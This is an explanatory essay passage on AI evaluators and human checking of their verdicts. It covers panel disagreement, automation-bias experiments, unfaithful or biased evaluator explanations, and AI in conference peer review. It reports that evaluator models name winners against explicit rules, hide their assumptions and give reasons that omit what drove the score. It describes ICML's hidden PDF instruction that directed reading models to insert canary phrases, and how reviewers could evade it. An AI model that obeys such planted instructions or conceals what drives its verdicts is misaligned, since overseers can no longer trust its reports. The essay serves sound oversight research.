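They tested how six open-weight models, which anyone can download, handle such conflicts with step-by-step reasoning switched off. The models compared pairs of short answers and received the exact pass or fail result for each answer on five criteria, so they had nothing to interpret. The models were instructed to choose an answer only if it was better on at least one criterion and worse on none, and to report the result as undetermined if each answer was better on something. They were not allowed to use weights, priorities or majority voting.

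All six models handled every clear case correctly. But on the 1,345 conflicts, they named a winner between 9% and 81% of the time, depending on the model. Pan and colleagues then swapped the order of the answers and found 577 choices that didn't depend on position. In all 577, the model chose the answer that won on more criteria, even though the instructions had forbidden deciding by majority.

Reasoning largely fixed this problem. Three models with reasoning switched on broke the rule only twice in 9,720 judgments. However, a model can only follow a rule for trade-offs if someone gives it one. OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol judged 200 conflicts twice each, reading the answers themselves, and never named a winner when it had the rule. When the instructions left trade-offs open, it named a winner in 176 of the 400 judgments, and in 119 of those it did not state the assumption it relied on. Fifty-two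 of those 119 responses gave only the criterion results and a winner, without explaining how the results led to that winner. The required output format also differed between the two tests, which may explain some of the difference.

Models can also make an unstated choice within a single criterion. Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026), in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, discuss cases where a term has several legitimate meanings and a model settles on one. In 2023, an Iowa school district used ChatGPT to screen its library catalogue under a law against books that depict "sex acts". When a court or legislature interprets a contested term, it has to justify its reading, and others can challenge it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues argue that when a model interprets the term, this authority passes to the people who designed and deployed the model. At the bank, a "sound" business plan could be one likely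 to make a large profit or one likely to keep the bakery open for five years. The officer can't assess a "no" under that heading unless she knows which meaning the evaluator used.

### Relying on another person's scores

The bank could define its terms, fix its weights and still give the officer verdicts she would reject. Pan and colleagues demonstrated this problem using human scores from MultiPref, a dataset in which four people compared each pair of AI answers on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, and also gave an overall preference. They applied their rule, under which the winner must be better on at least one criterion and worse on none, to each person's own three scores. Across 2,707 comparisons, the rule's result contradicted that person's overall preference only 16 times (0.6%).

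They then replaced each person's three scores with the average of the other three people's scores. The rule and the person's overall preference stayed the same, but contradictions rose from 16 to 780, or 28.8%. To check whether averaging had caused the increase, they repeated the test with a single other person's scores. On the 2,175 comparisons where every version of the test gave a winner, disagreement was still 29.4 percentage points higher than with the person's own scores.

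An officer who approves a verdict built from other evaluators' scores may be in a similar position. Even if the software applied the bank's rule perfectly to a complete table of scores, she might have decided more than a quarter of the cases differently. The figure could be higher or lower for AI evaluators, since this test used only human ones. The 0.6% may be misleadingly low, because people sometimes adjust their scores on separate criteria to fit a preference they already have. The test also measures agreement with a particular person, who could be wrong.

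Cao and colleagues got a more encouraging result from a small study of people. Seven raters looked at 21 cases on which the models had disagreed. On average, two raters agreed on which answer was better 57.6% of the time, but they agreed on individual attributes 92.8% of the time. The researchers had selected the cases, so the figures may not be typical. The attributes were also often narrower than those in MultiPref, and people probably find it easier to agree on which answer is more specific than on which is more helpful. This suggests that the officer can rely on someone else's scores more safely when the criteria are narrow.

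Pan and colleagues also found 23 pairs of MultiPref answers on which all four raters saw the same conflict between criteria. GPT-6.1-sol, given the explicit rule, still named a winner in 16 of its 45 usable responses. Each time, it had applied the rule correctly to its own scores, which showed no conflict. An auditor who checked only whether the verdict followed from the scores would have found nothing wrong.

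### Treating disagreement as a reason to involve a person

*Who judges the judges?* (Dussert, 2026) proposes using disagreement within a panel to decide when a person should step in. The preprint presents GOVLLM, open-source software that monitors the answers an institution's AI systems give and checks them against legal and security requirements.

In GOVLLM, an administrator lists the criteria for each use of AI and gives every criterion a weight and a minimum score. The software assigns each criterion to a particular model. One model might check privacy in the role of a data protection lawyer, while another looks for prompt injection, an attempt to slip unauthorised instructions into an AI system's input. The software calculates the overall score as a weighted average of the criterion scores. If the system being monitored falls below the minimum on any criterion, the software stops sending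 it work, however high its overall score. A person must approve each new system before it goes into use.

To measure disagreement, GOVLLM has several evaluators score the same answer on all the criteria and calculates the variance of their overall scores:

σ² = (1/J) × Σ(Sⱼ − S̄)²

Each evaluator gives the answer an overall score. If the variance of these scores reaches a limit set by the administrator, the software flags the answer for a person to decide. Dussert argues that disagreement may reveal a real grey area in the law, which a vote would hide.

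Sending disagreements to a person fits badly with the rest of GOVLLM's design. In normal use, GOVLLM assigns only one evaluator to each criterion, so there is no second evaluator to disagree with it. Several evaluators score the same criteria only in a separate testing module.

The variance of overall scores can also miss serious disagreements. Suppose privacy and transparency count equally, and one evaluator scores an answer 1 for privacy and 0 for transparency while the other does the reverse. Both overall scores are 0.5, so the variance is zero and the software flags nothing, although the evaluators disagree completely on both criteria. Measuring the variance separately for each criterion would solve this, but each criterion would then need at least two evaluators.

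Dussert tested four small models as evaluators on 49 example answers. Dussert had labelled each answer on four yes-or-no questions, such as whether it acknowledges its limitations. Averaged over three question orders, the models agreed with the labels between 51.5% and 69.1% of the time, compared with about 50% for a coin toss. One change of order lowered the best model's agreement on privacy from 77.5% to 52.5%. On a separate set of prompts, the weakest model's written reasons matched its scores about 93% of the time, so a person reading them would have had little warning that it was unreliable.

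A panel with a specialised evaluator for each criterion reached 72.6% agreement, compared with 69.1% for the best single model. But Dussert chose the best model for each criterion using the same 49 cases on which the panel was then scored. A panel chosen this way can't do worse than the best single model on those cases, so the gain doesn't show that specialisation would help with new ones. The sample is also very small, and Dussert estimates a margin of error of at least 15 percentage points for each criterion, and perhaps 30.

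The preprint leaves the central idea, that disagreement between evaluators indicates legal uncertainty, for future research. Evaluators could also disagree because of the order of the questions or because one of them misread the answer. No outside legal expert checked the labels, and nobody arbitrated the flagged cases as part of the study. The study therefore provides no evidence that a person would receive the right cases or decide them well.

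### How many errors reach the person

Disagreement can be useful even if it doesn't indicate legal uncertainty, as long as it is more common among wrong verdicts than right ones. Pan and colleagues tested a related way of selecting cases on HUMAINE, a dataset in which people scored AI answers on four criteria and chose an overall winner. They weighted the criteria equally to produce 26,710 verdicts, then selected those for which weightings between 20% and 40% per criterion did not all favour the same answer. These made up 8.3% of the verdicts but included 263 of the 487 wrong ones, or 54%. Reviewing only the selected verdicts would have missed the other 46%. The scores also came from people, so the result may not carry over to AI evaluators.

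Suppose the bank's evaluators judge 10,000 loan applications and disagree on 12% of them, so 1,200 go to the officer. At six minutes each, they take her 120 hours, or three working weeks. If the panel's verdict is wrong on 500 applications and the evaluators are unanimous on 40% of these, perhaps because their models share the same weakness, 200 errors never reach the officer.

| | Evaluators disagree | Evaluators agree | All applications |
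|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | 1,200 | 8,800 | 10,000 |
| Wrong verdicts | 300 | 200 | 500 |
| Hours to read them all | 120 | 880 | 1,000 |
| Hours per wrong verdict | 0.4 | 4.4 | 2 |

Even if the officer corrects every wrong verdict sent to her, the error rate falls only from 5% to 2%, and people checking AI verdicts may well not correct them all. Her time is still well spent, because a quarter of the applications she receives have the wrong verdict. Finding the other 200 errors by reading the remaining applications would take 11 times as long per error.

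These numbers can vary widely between panels. With nine models that disagreed as often as Kohli's did, the bank would miss only about a tenth of its errors, but the officer would need 681 hours to read 6,810 applications. The bank could send her only the close votes, which would miss more errors, or give her less time for each application. Whoever sets the threshold decides how many errors the bank leaves uncorrected, so that person should be as easy to identify as whoever chose the voting rule.

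The reason the evaluators disagree determines what the officer needs to decide an application. If they disagree about whether the baker missed a payment, she can check the file. If they agree on the facts but weigh them differently, more reading won't help, and she needs a policy on how to weigh them or the authority to apply her own judgment. The application should therefore reach her with the disputed fact or weighting identified.

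Nobody at the bank has looked at the grounds for the 8,800 unanimous verdicts. The manager who approved the system can explain why the bank sends some applications to an officer and not others, but can't give reasons for a particular refusal without opening the file. If the baker's application is one of the 200 errors, the first person to read it may be whoever handles her complaint.

Running the same evaluator again is unlikely to expose errors of this kind. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) tested evaluators on 2,160 simulated conversations between an AI agent and airline or retail customers. One model gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time when it judged a conversation twice, but it passed at least 10 of the 11 conversations in which the agent had made a change that company policy forbade, such as cancelling a booking. A simple rule caught all 11 by comparing whether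 the agent made a change with whether the test's answer key called for one. A working service usually has no answer key, but the bank could still use similar checks wherever its own records contain the relevant fact, for instance by confirming that any missed payment cited in a refusal appears in the applicant's account.

The bank can also send the officer a random sample of the unanimous verdicts. A 5% sample would add 440 applications and 44 hours to her work, and she would expect to find about ten of the 200 errors. The other 190 or so would remain, but the bank would have a rough estimate of how often its evaluators are wrong when they all agree.

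## Experiments on people who check AI verdicts

The loan officer now has a record of how the panel reached each verdict, and the bank sends her the applications most likely to need attention. This helps the baker only if the officer notices when the panel is wrong. Researchers have studied whether people notice such mistakes by giving them AI verdicts, some known to be wrong, and varying how much they see of the grounds for each verdict. In several of these experiments, seeing more made people more likely to accept a verdict, even a wrong one. They did better when they could quickly check the grounds against a source.

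### How experiments measure automation bias

Automation bias is older than language models. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) traces it to research on aviation and lists later studies in medicine, the military, recruitment and public administration. The bias is hard to prevent because technical, psychological and social causes can act together. European law now names it as a risk to human oversight.

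A person who accepts a wrong verdict might have made the same mistake alone, so her error isn't enough to show automation bias. To tell the difference, researchers can compare people who see the AI's verdicts with people who judge the same cases unaided, or they can ask each person for an answer before and after she sees the verdict and count how often she switches from a right answer to a wrong one. Both methods need cases with known right answers. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that for many real decisions nobody can establish what the unbiased outcome would have been, so automation bias is difficult to prove in a working institution.

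Experiments also have to count how often people reject correct AI verdicts. Someone who rejects every verdict never shows automation bias, but she also rejects all the correct ones. And if the AI is right more often than not, anything that makes people accept more verdicts, whether right or wrong, will raise their accuracy, even if they get no better at spotting mistakes.

### Earlier findings

In a 2022 review of policies that require people to oversee government algorithms, Ben Green argued that people mostly can't do the checking these policies depend on. In 2021, Buçinca and colleagues had people commit to an answer before seeing the AI's advice, which reduced over-reliance but took more effort. Lu and colleagues found that a second opinion that disagreed with the AI made people rely on the AI less, whether or not the AI was right, according to a summary in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*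 (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026).

In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two did alone. People were more likely to improve the result when they were already better than the AI at the task.

Few experiments test panels of AI systems directly. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) note in *More Isn't Always Better* that most research on AI advice has assumed a single adviser. Of the four experiments below, only theirs used several separate AI systems, and those systems were much simpler than language models.

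### Seeing the parts of a verdict

Mishra and colleagues asked 240 people in Germany and Austria to judge whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable or too high. All of them had bought or evaluated used cars before, but not professionally. Each judged 16 cars with help from GPT-5.1, which had assessed every car three times, once from the photographs, once from the specifications, and once from both. Everyone saw the verdict based on both. Half the participants also saw the other two verdicts, and half of each group received written explanations. Three car experts had decided which prices were reasonable.

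The researchers chose the cars so that the combined verdict was right 75% of the time, whether or not the separate verdicts agreed. Participants trusted the combined verdict more when the separate verdicts agreed, even though it was no more likely to be right.

| Separate verdicts | Right verdicts accepted | Wrong verdicts reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed, but hidden | 70.8% | 37.5% |
| Agreed and visible | 80.0% | 25.0% |
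| Disagreed, but hidden | 68.8% | 46.2% |
| Disagreed and visible | 69.4% | 46.7% |

When people could see that the separate verdicts agreed, they accepted more correct verdicts and more wrong ones, while seeing disagreement had almost no effect. Overall, seeing the separate verdicts raised accuracy by 2.2 percentage points, too small a difference to distinguish from chance in this experiment.

Explanations raised accuracy by about three points because people accepted more of the right verdicts. People reversed 37.7% of the wrong verdicts with explanations and 40.0% without, so the explanations did not help them find mistakes. Accuracy was 66.9% for the group that saw everything and 61.8% for the group that saw only the combined verdict, whereas accepting every verdict would have given 75%.

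The experiment is a limited guide to the bank. Participants never learned whether their answers were right, and the researchers didn't record whether they had looked at the separate verdicts. Each explanation covered only one source, so participants weren't told why the photographs and the specifications supported different answers. Agreement in a real panel can also be informative, as it was in Kohli's. But if the officer behaves like these participants, the baker's cash flow score of 81 will do little to make her look again, and four low scores would make her less likely to look again.

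### Unanimous and divided panels

In Tsuchiya and Baba's main study, 260 Japanese-speaking crowd workers received advice from one, three or five AI advisers. The advisers were decision trees, simple programs that make predictions by applying a series of tests to the data, and each was right 70% of the time. GPT-4o turned the main factors behind each prediction into a short explanation. Participants predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether someone would want a second date. For each of 50 cases, they gave an answer, read the advice, and answered again.

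Participants' first answers were right about 64% of the time. On the income and dating tasks, people with three advisers ended up about three or four percentage points more accurate than people with one, but there was no significant difference on the reoffending task. People with five advisers were not significantly more accurate than people with one on any task.

Unanimity had a larger effect. These are the results for three advisers when a participant's first answer differed from the majority's:

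| | Income | Reoffending | Dating |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Switched to a right majority** | | | |
| Panel unanimous | 90% | 54% | 59% |
| One adviser dissented | 46% | 31% | 37% |
| **Kept a right answer against a wrong majority** | | | |
| Panel unanimous | 21% | 42% | 32% |
| One adviser dissented | 60% | 75% | 65% |

When all three advisers were wrong, most people who had been right changed their answer. One dissenting adviser made them about two to three times as likely to keep it. Dissent also made people less willing to follow a majority that was right, so it seems to have made them more cautious in general without helping them tell good advice from bad.

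With five advisers, a single dissent still clearly reduced switching on two of the three tasks. A three-to-two split reduced it much further, but people were no more accurate after reading the advice than before. Some participants wrote that they had treated the majority as evidence, while others said that repeated similar opinions felt like pressure.

Dissent had an effect here but not in the car experiment, perhaps because of how people saw it. Tsuchiya and Baba's participants answered first, then read each adviser's opinion in turn. Mishra and colleagues' participants also saw a combined verdict, which may have made the disagreement look settled. The bank could therefore show its officer the four scores and their reasons before the average. The effects may differ in size for her, since the participants were not professionals and the advisers were not language models.

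### Evidence without a verdict

A record gives the officer both the panel's verdict and its grounds, but the bank could show her only one of them. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment at Google DeepMind in which people checked whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. An AI evaluator had already searched the web for each sentence, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and given a verdict with a confidence score. The people were split into ten groups of about 72. Nine groups saw different parts of the evaluator's output, and the tenth worked unaided.

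The main results concern 280 sentences on which the evaluator had low confidence, similar to the uncertain applications that the bank sends to its officer. The evaluator was right on only 60.5% of them. People who saw its quotations, reasoning and verdict were right 86% of the time when the evaluator was right. When it was wrong, they did significantly worse than people who had no help.

People who saw only the search results and quotations gained less when the evaluator was right, scoring 79.3% compared with 71.3% for the unaided group. But they lost nothing when it was wrong, scoring 64.0% compared with 61.5%. This was the only kind of help that significantly improved accuracy across the 280 sentences. Another group read one AI argument that the sentence was accurate and one that it was not. This neither helped nor hurt, and Jain and colleagues suggest that people may have ignored both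 arguments.

The effects changed with practice. In a later round, unaided people from the same pool were right on 82.7% of all 1,918 sentences, up from 75.1% in the first round. Quotations no longer helped people on the difficult sentences, and seeing everything, including the verdict and confidence score, made people less accurate than they were without help. A bank that tests its display on new officers would need to test it again once they have experience.

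### Reasons that people can look up

Law students did well with a tool that gave them verdicts and reasons together, but the tool linked each reason to a passage in a court file. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) describe it in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*. They built it for courts reviewing requests for default judgment, a ruling against someone who hasn't defended the case. In the debt cases they studied, the company claiming the money must meet seven requirements, such as proving when the debtor last paid. For each requirement, the tool gives a verdict, a short explanation and quotations from the file. It discards any quotation it can't find in the original documents.

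After 80 minutes of training, 66 students reviewed cases with or without the tool, taking up to ten minutes per case. Those with the tool judged requirements correctly 5.3 percentage points more often and spent 25.9% less time on each. They rejected 82% of the cases that had a defect serious enough to bar a judgment, compared with 73% for unaided students, though there were only 11 such cases. They also accepted 91% of the cases without such a defect, compared with 82% for unaided students. They caught most of the tool's mistakes but accepted some that unaided students avoided.

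Worledge and colleagues suggest that AI may help most when people can verify an answer faster than they can find it. A student can confirm a payment date in seconds once the right page is open. Mishra and colleagues' participants had no similar way to confirm that a car was overpriced.

It is less clear how much the students' own checking contributed. On six of the seven requirements, students with the tool were one to three percentage points more accurate than the tool alone, but this advantage was not statistically significant. Much of the improvement could have come from following a tool that was usually right. The bank officer would probably still catch a false claim about a missed payment more easily than a poor judgment about whether a business plan is sound.

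### Whether the stated reasons produced the verdict

Even a reason that the officer can verify may have played no part in the verdict. Researchers call a stated reason faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. Worledge and colleagues cite 2023 work by Turpin and colleagues showing that language models' explanations are not always faithful. Researchers have since looked for hidden influences on AI evaluators by changing something that shouldn't matter and checking whether the verdict changes.

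In *The Silent Judge* (2025), evaluators favoured answers labelled as written in 2025 over those labelled as written in 1950, and answers labelled as human over those labelled as a language model's. The paper's subtitle calls this bias "unacknowledged". *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) ruled out differences in authorship by using two summaries from the same model, with one labelled as the work of a language model and the other as the work of an older technique. Depending on the evaluator, the labels shifted choices by 29 to 51 percentage points towards the summary that the labels favoured. Prompting the evaluators to reason step by step increased the effect in all five, to as much as 71 points.

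Evaluators that gather their own evidence can have the same problem. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) describes two evaluators that checked whether software had moved a database correctly. Both confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived. One had also received a false warning attributed to an expert, and it failed the software with a score of 0.70, while the other gave 0.99. Someone who checked the row count would have found it correct and still not known why the evaluator failed the software.

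The loan officer can still check the evaluator's stated reason against the bakery's file. If the evaluator cites two missed loan payments, and the file shows them and they are serious enough, she can adopt this as her own reason for refusing, whatever produced the score. But she can't conclude that nothing else affected the score. If the evaluator lowered it partly because of the bakery's postcode, its explanation could describe thin profit margins accurately without mentioning the postcode.

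Finding such influences requires tests on many applications. Worledge and colleagues ran 155 court cases through their tool eight times each, changing the defendant's name to suggest a different race or gender. Average accuracy differed by less than one percentage point between groups. This is good evidence that names had little effect on the tool's accuracy, but the researchers left addresses and spending patterns for later work. An officer who has ten minutes to review one file can't run a test like this, so whoever maintains the evaluators must do it.

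The evaluator's verdict might not have caused the institution's decision. *Who Makes the Decision?* (2026), a paper on software for detecting illegal cryptocurrency transactions, notes that a fixed rule may use the same misleading information as an AI evaluator and produce the same result. Suppose the bank's software automatically refuses anyone below a certain credit score. The evaluator's paragraph about the baker's business plan might then accurately explain its own verdict but have nothing to do with the refusal. The officer would need the record to show which step decided the case.

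### Using judgment and improving accuracy

Checking can involve real judgment without making the results much more accurate. Suppose a panel gives 1,000 verdicts, 50 of them wrong, and three officers each review all 1,000. Officer A reads every file closely and reverses 60% of the wrong verdicts and 3% of the right ones. Officer B reverses 20% of the wrong ones and 0.5% of the right ones. Officer C confirms everything.

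| | Wrong verdicts corrected | Right verdicts spoiled | Errors remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer A | 30 | about 28 | about 48 |
| Officer B | 10 | about 5 | about 45 |
| Officer C | 0 | 0 | 50 |

Officer A finds three times as many of the panel's mistakes as Officer B, but more errors remain after her review than after Officer B's because she also reverses some correct verdicts. She does this rarely, but with 950 correct verdicts, even a low rate produces many new mistakes.

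Let p be the share of verdicts that are wrong, c the share of wrong verdicts that the officer corrects, and s the share of right verdicts that she wrongly reverses. Checking reduces errors only if pc > (1 − p)s, or c/s > (1 − p)/p. If 5% of verdicts are wrong, the officer has to be more than 19 times as likely to reverse a wrong verdict as a right one. Officer A's ratio is 20, so she barely improves on the panel, while Officer B's is 40.

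A ratio of 1 would mean that an officer's reversals had nothing to do with whether the panel was wrong. If Officer A had reversed the same number of verdicts at random, she would have corrected about 3 wrong verdicts and overturned about 56 right ones. Her actual ratio is strong evidence that she can tell right verdicts from wrong ones. An officer with a ratio of 10 would also be showing fairly good judgment, but she would leave the bank with more errors than if she had confirmed every verdict.

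This happened in the car experiment, where participants across all conditions reversed about 39% of the wrong verdicts and 28% of the right ones, a ratio of 1.4. They had some ability to spot mistakes, but with a quarter of the verdicts wrong, they needed a ratio above 3 to be more accurate than the AI. The required ratio rises as evaluators improve. If only 10 of the bank's 1,000 verdicts were wrong, it would be 99.

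A bank that cares only about the number of errors should prefer Officer B. A bank that also cares about the harm they do would need to know which errors each officer makes, since refusing 28 good applicants does different harm from approving 28 bad ones. The totals don't show whether either officer can answer for a particular refusal. Officer A read the files, so she can give her reasons even for the verdicts she changed from right to wrong, and a committee can tell her why those reasons were poor. Officer B might have done the same, or she might have looked up one fact in each file and confirmed the remaining verdicts without reading further. Officer C might have read every file and agreed with the panel each time, or read none of them.

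### Tests of whether someone is really checking

The bank can plant applications with known wrong verdicts in the officer's ordinary work and remove them before any letter goes out. The share she catches is a rough estimate of c. If she catches 12 out of 20, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%. Some of the planted verdicts should be unanimous and come with convincing reasons, because people seem to miss such errors most often. The bank also needs a second person to review some of her reversals, or it won't know how many right verdicts she wrongly reverses.

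Planted errors may change the behaviour they are supposed to measure. In *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI*, Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati (2026) gave some of their 56 student participants deliberately wrong AI answers to questions about videos. These students were less willing to hand a similar task to the AI in future, although the groups were small and uneven. Across the study, participants said in 59% of trials that next time they would use the AI and verify its output. The study recorded only this intention, so it doesn't show how many would have verified anything. The researchers propose logging what people hand over, what they inspect and when they take back control, but they have not yet tried this.

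Reversal rates are easier to collect but hard to interpret on their own. Worledge and colleagues looked at 92 requests for default judgment that a Los Angeles court had handled without their tool. The court had rejected none of them, but the researchers audited the files and found six with defects that should have prevented a judgment. Without the audit, readers could have taken the absence of rejections to mean that every request was sound. The bank could make a similar comparison by having a second officer judge a random sample of applications without seeing the panel's verdicts.

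Time per case can show that a proper check was impossible. Attorneys at the same court spend about four minutes on a case, and the sampled files averaged about 55 pages, which leaves around four seconds per page. Trained research assistants took 14.1 minutes to apply the researchers' guidelines to a case. But a longer time doesn't prove that anyone checked. Mishra and colleagues made participants keep each car on the screen for at least 20 seconds, which shows only that the page was open. A shorter time can also be a good sign, since the law students became faster and more accurate when they had quotations to look up.

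Asking the officer to decide before she sees the verdict gives more direct evidence, because the bank can then count how often she changes her mind and check whether she was right to. The verdict can still influence her afterwards. Tsuchiya and Baba's participants all answered first, and most still gave up right answers when three advisers unanimously contradicted them. Deciding first also takes the officer nearly as long as working without the panel, so the bank might require it only for a random sample of applications.

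In a small workplace study, *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (2026), five reviewers checked AI-generated video adverts with the help of AI evaluators that flagged possible problems. The reviewers accepted 75% of the flags about how a product looked, although only 46% of such flags matched labels made without the evaluators' help. With the flags visible, one reviewer marked 59% of scenes as faulty, close to the other reviewers' 64%. When that reviewer and a newcomer reviewed 60 of the adverts with the flags hidden, the reviewer marked far fewer scenes than the newcomer did. Some of the reviewers' agreement therefore seems to have come from the flags. Likewise, if two loan officers both refuse the baker after reading the same panel's verdict, their agreement may be weaker evidence than two independent opinions.

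## AI-assisted peer review at machine-learning conferences

Machine-learning researchers publish much of their work at conferences, where other researchers review each submission before the organisers accept or reject it. The number of submissions has grown very quickly. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) report in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* that the AAAI Conference on Artificial Intelligence received more than 30,000 submissions for 2026, about twice as many as the year before. Some reviewers have used language models to help, even where the rules forbid it. Unlike the bank's loan officer, these reviewers are experts in what they judge. The conferences have also published fairly detailed accounts of what happened.

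### Who answers for an acceptance

At the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), each reviewer reads about five or six papers. She describes each paper's strengths and weaknesses and gives an overall recommendation on a six-point scale. The authors can reply, and the reviewer must then explain her final recommendation in writing. An area chair, a more senior researcher, reads the reviews and the discussion, recommends acceptance or rejection, and summarises the reasons. Senior area chairs make initial decisions with the area chairs, then finalise them with the programme chairs, who run the conference. The reviewer is responsible for her review, the area chair for the recommendation to accept or reject, and the programme chairs for the final decision.

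In principle, a reviewer meets the four conditions better than the loan officer does, though this doesn't ensure that she reads the paper. She has the whole submission, and ICML expects her to have published at least two papers of her own. She has four weeks and full control over what she writes, and the area chair can ask her to justify or revise it.

### Two policies at ICML 2026

The organisers of ICML 2026 surveyed past reviewers about the use of language models in peer review, and the 74 who responded were divided (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2025, *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews*). About 40% strongly preferred to review under a complete ban, while about 30% strongly preferred a policy that allowed some use. About half would require a ban for reviews of their own papers.

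ICML therefore wrote two policies and assigned one to each reviewer. Under Policy A, reviewers could not use language models at any stage, except inadvertently, through tools such as search engines and spelling checkers. Under Policy B, they could ask a model to explain concepts, find related work and polish text they had written. They could not ask it to summarise the paper, assess its strengths and weaknesses, outline or write the review, or suggest questions for the authors. Under both policies, reviewers remained responsible for everything in their reviews.

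Policy B was meant to keep judgment with the reviewer, but organisers can rarely tell whether she asked a model to explain a theorem or to find its flaws. Policy A is simpler to enforce because almost any use of a model breaks it. Authors who didn't want anyone to put their work into a model could require Policy A for their papers. ICML assigned Policy A only to reviewers who had chosen it or said that either policy was acceptable. The review form asked every reviewer to confirm that she had followed her assigned policy.

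### Hidden prompts and 497 rejected papers

On 18 March 2026, ICML announced that hundreds of reviewers had used language models in violation of Policy A. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) explains how the organisers caught the reviewers.

1. They made a dictionary of 170,000 phrases and drew two at random for each paper.
2. They hid an instruction in the paper's PDF, telling any language model that read it to include both phrases in the review. A person reading the PDF would not see this instruction.
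3. They looked for the two phrases in the reviews that came back.
4. A person checked each match, in case the reviewer was only reporting that she had found the hidden text.

The chance of drawing any given pair of phrases was less than one in ten billion, so a reviewer was very unlikely to use the right pair by accident. Agarwal and colleagues put the probability of wrongly flagging even one Policy A review at 0.0001. The method came from *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* (Rao, Kumar and colleagues, 2025). Nihar Shah, who co-wrote that paper, was also ICML's scientific integrity chair.

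ICML's organisers found violations in 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, by 506 reviewers, and deleted all 795 reviews. They also removed 51 of the reviewers from the reviewer pool and deleted the rest of their reviews, because more than half of each one's reviews contained violations.

ICML also rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions. It normally requires each submission to name one of its authors as a "reciprocal reviewer", who reviews other people's papers in return. If that person had broken Policy A, ICML rejected the submission. The 497 papers were linked to 398 reciprocal reviewers. The first version of the announcement wrongly linked them to all 506 reviewers, and ICML corrected it on 26 March. ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* allows the organisers to reject a negligent reviewer's own submissions "regardless of the merit of the submission".

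The penalty fell unevenly. The other 108 reviewers had broken the same promise, but they weren't reciprocal reviewers for any active submission, so ICML had no paper to reject on this ground. Co-authors, however, had their paper rejected even if they knew nothing about the review. Penalizing co-authors may deter violations, since it gives them a reason to choose their reciprocal reviewer carefully, but the penalty poorly matches each person's responsibility.

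### What the hidden phrases could show

A match was strong evidence that a model had processed the paper and that some of the model's output was in the review. Agarwal and colleagues claim only this, and say they aren't judging the quality of the reviews or the reviewers' intentions.

The 795 reviews are also a minimum. In tests shortly before the submission deadline, most models followed the hidden instruction more than 80% of the time, but not always. The technique was publicly known for almost the whole review period, and reviewers could avoid detection by removing the hidden text or rewriting the model's output. The 1% figure is a share of all reviews, including those under Policy B, so the rate among reviewers who had agreed not to use models must have been higher.

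One Policy A reviewer might study a paper closely, write pages of notes, and give the notes and the PDF to a model to turn into fluent English. Another might upload only the PDF and submit the model's review without reading it. Both reviews might contain the hidden phrases, but only the first reviewer could defend her objections. A third reviewer, who skims the abstract and types a few vague complaints herself, would pass the check. Ordinary detection software wouldn't solve this problem, since Rao and colleagues note that it can't reliably tell a review a model wrote from one it only polished.

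The difference between the first two reviewers didn't matter for enforcing Policy A, because both had broken the rule. It did matter under Policy B, where ICML told area chairs not to disregard a review just because it contained the phrases. They were to take the review at face value, but could give it less weight if it was poor or if the reviewers failed to respond adequately to a reasonable reply from the authors. This comes closer to testing answerability than the hidden phrases do, because it depends on whether the reviewer can defend what she wrote. A person checked each review flagged under Policy A, but Agarwal and colleagues don't mention anyone asking the reviewer to explain her objections.

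### Labelled AI reviews at AAAI-26

AAAI openly used AI in its review process, which ran from August to November 2025. Each of the 22,977 papers that entered full review received one AI review and at least two human reviews. The AI review was labeled as AI-generated, gave no score or recommendation, and did not replace a human reviewer.

Biswas and colleagues built a system in which a language model examined each paper in five stages, covering its story, presentation, experiments, correctness and significance. The model could run code to test calculations and search the web for earlier work. It then drafted a review, criticised the draft and revised it. The system produced all the reviews in less than a day for under $1 per paper, using credits donated by OpenAI, a sponsor of the conference.

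Senior committee members and area chairs could use the AI reviews when deciding which papers would advance to a second round. Authors could respond only if their paper advanced, so an AI review could count against a paper before its authors could point out the review's mistakes. This was also true of human reviews, but the committee could question the people who wrote them. If an area chair relied on an objection from the AI review, she had to be able to defend it herself.

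The organisers received 5,834 responses to a voluntary survey, of which 2,009 were about AI reviews and the rest about human ones. Respondents rated the AI reviews higher on six of nine criteria. The largest advantage was in identifying technical errors, at 0.67 points on a scale from −2 to 2. Respondents also thought the AI reviews were more likely to dwell on minor issues and to contain technical errors. The most common complaint in the written comments was that the AI reviews were poor at judging a paper's novelty and importance.

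Among reviewers and more senior committee members, 13.8% agreed that the AI review had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper, while 55.6% disagreed. This might mean most kept their own judgment, but people don't always notice what has influenced them, and many participants in the experiments on checking AI verdicts gave up correct answers. The pilot had no comparison group, because every paper received an AI review, so it can't establish whether the reviews influenced people's judgments more than they reported. Only 12 of the responses about AI reviews came from area chairs.

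Biswas and colleagues also tested the system on 783 altered versions of published papers, each containing an error that a language model had inserted. Another model judged whether the reviews had identified the errors. The final reviews identified 64% of them, compared with 43% for reviews written from a single prompt. For errors about a paper's significance, the stage that checked significance caught 53%, but the final review mentioned only 45%, so the system left out some problems it had found. The organisers kept the output of every stage for auditing, but an area chair who reads only the final review can't consider the problems it omits.

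### AI feedback on human reviews at ICLR 2025

The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) gave AI a smaller role, to comment on reviews people had already written. Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, tested this in a randomised study. Their system, built on Claude Sonnet 3.5, looked for vague criticisms, questions that the paper might already answer, and unprofessional remarks. About an hour after a reviewer submitted her review, it posted suggestions that only she and the programme chairs could see. She could ignore them, and they played no part in the decision on the paper.

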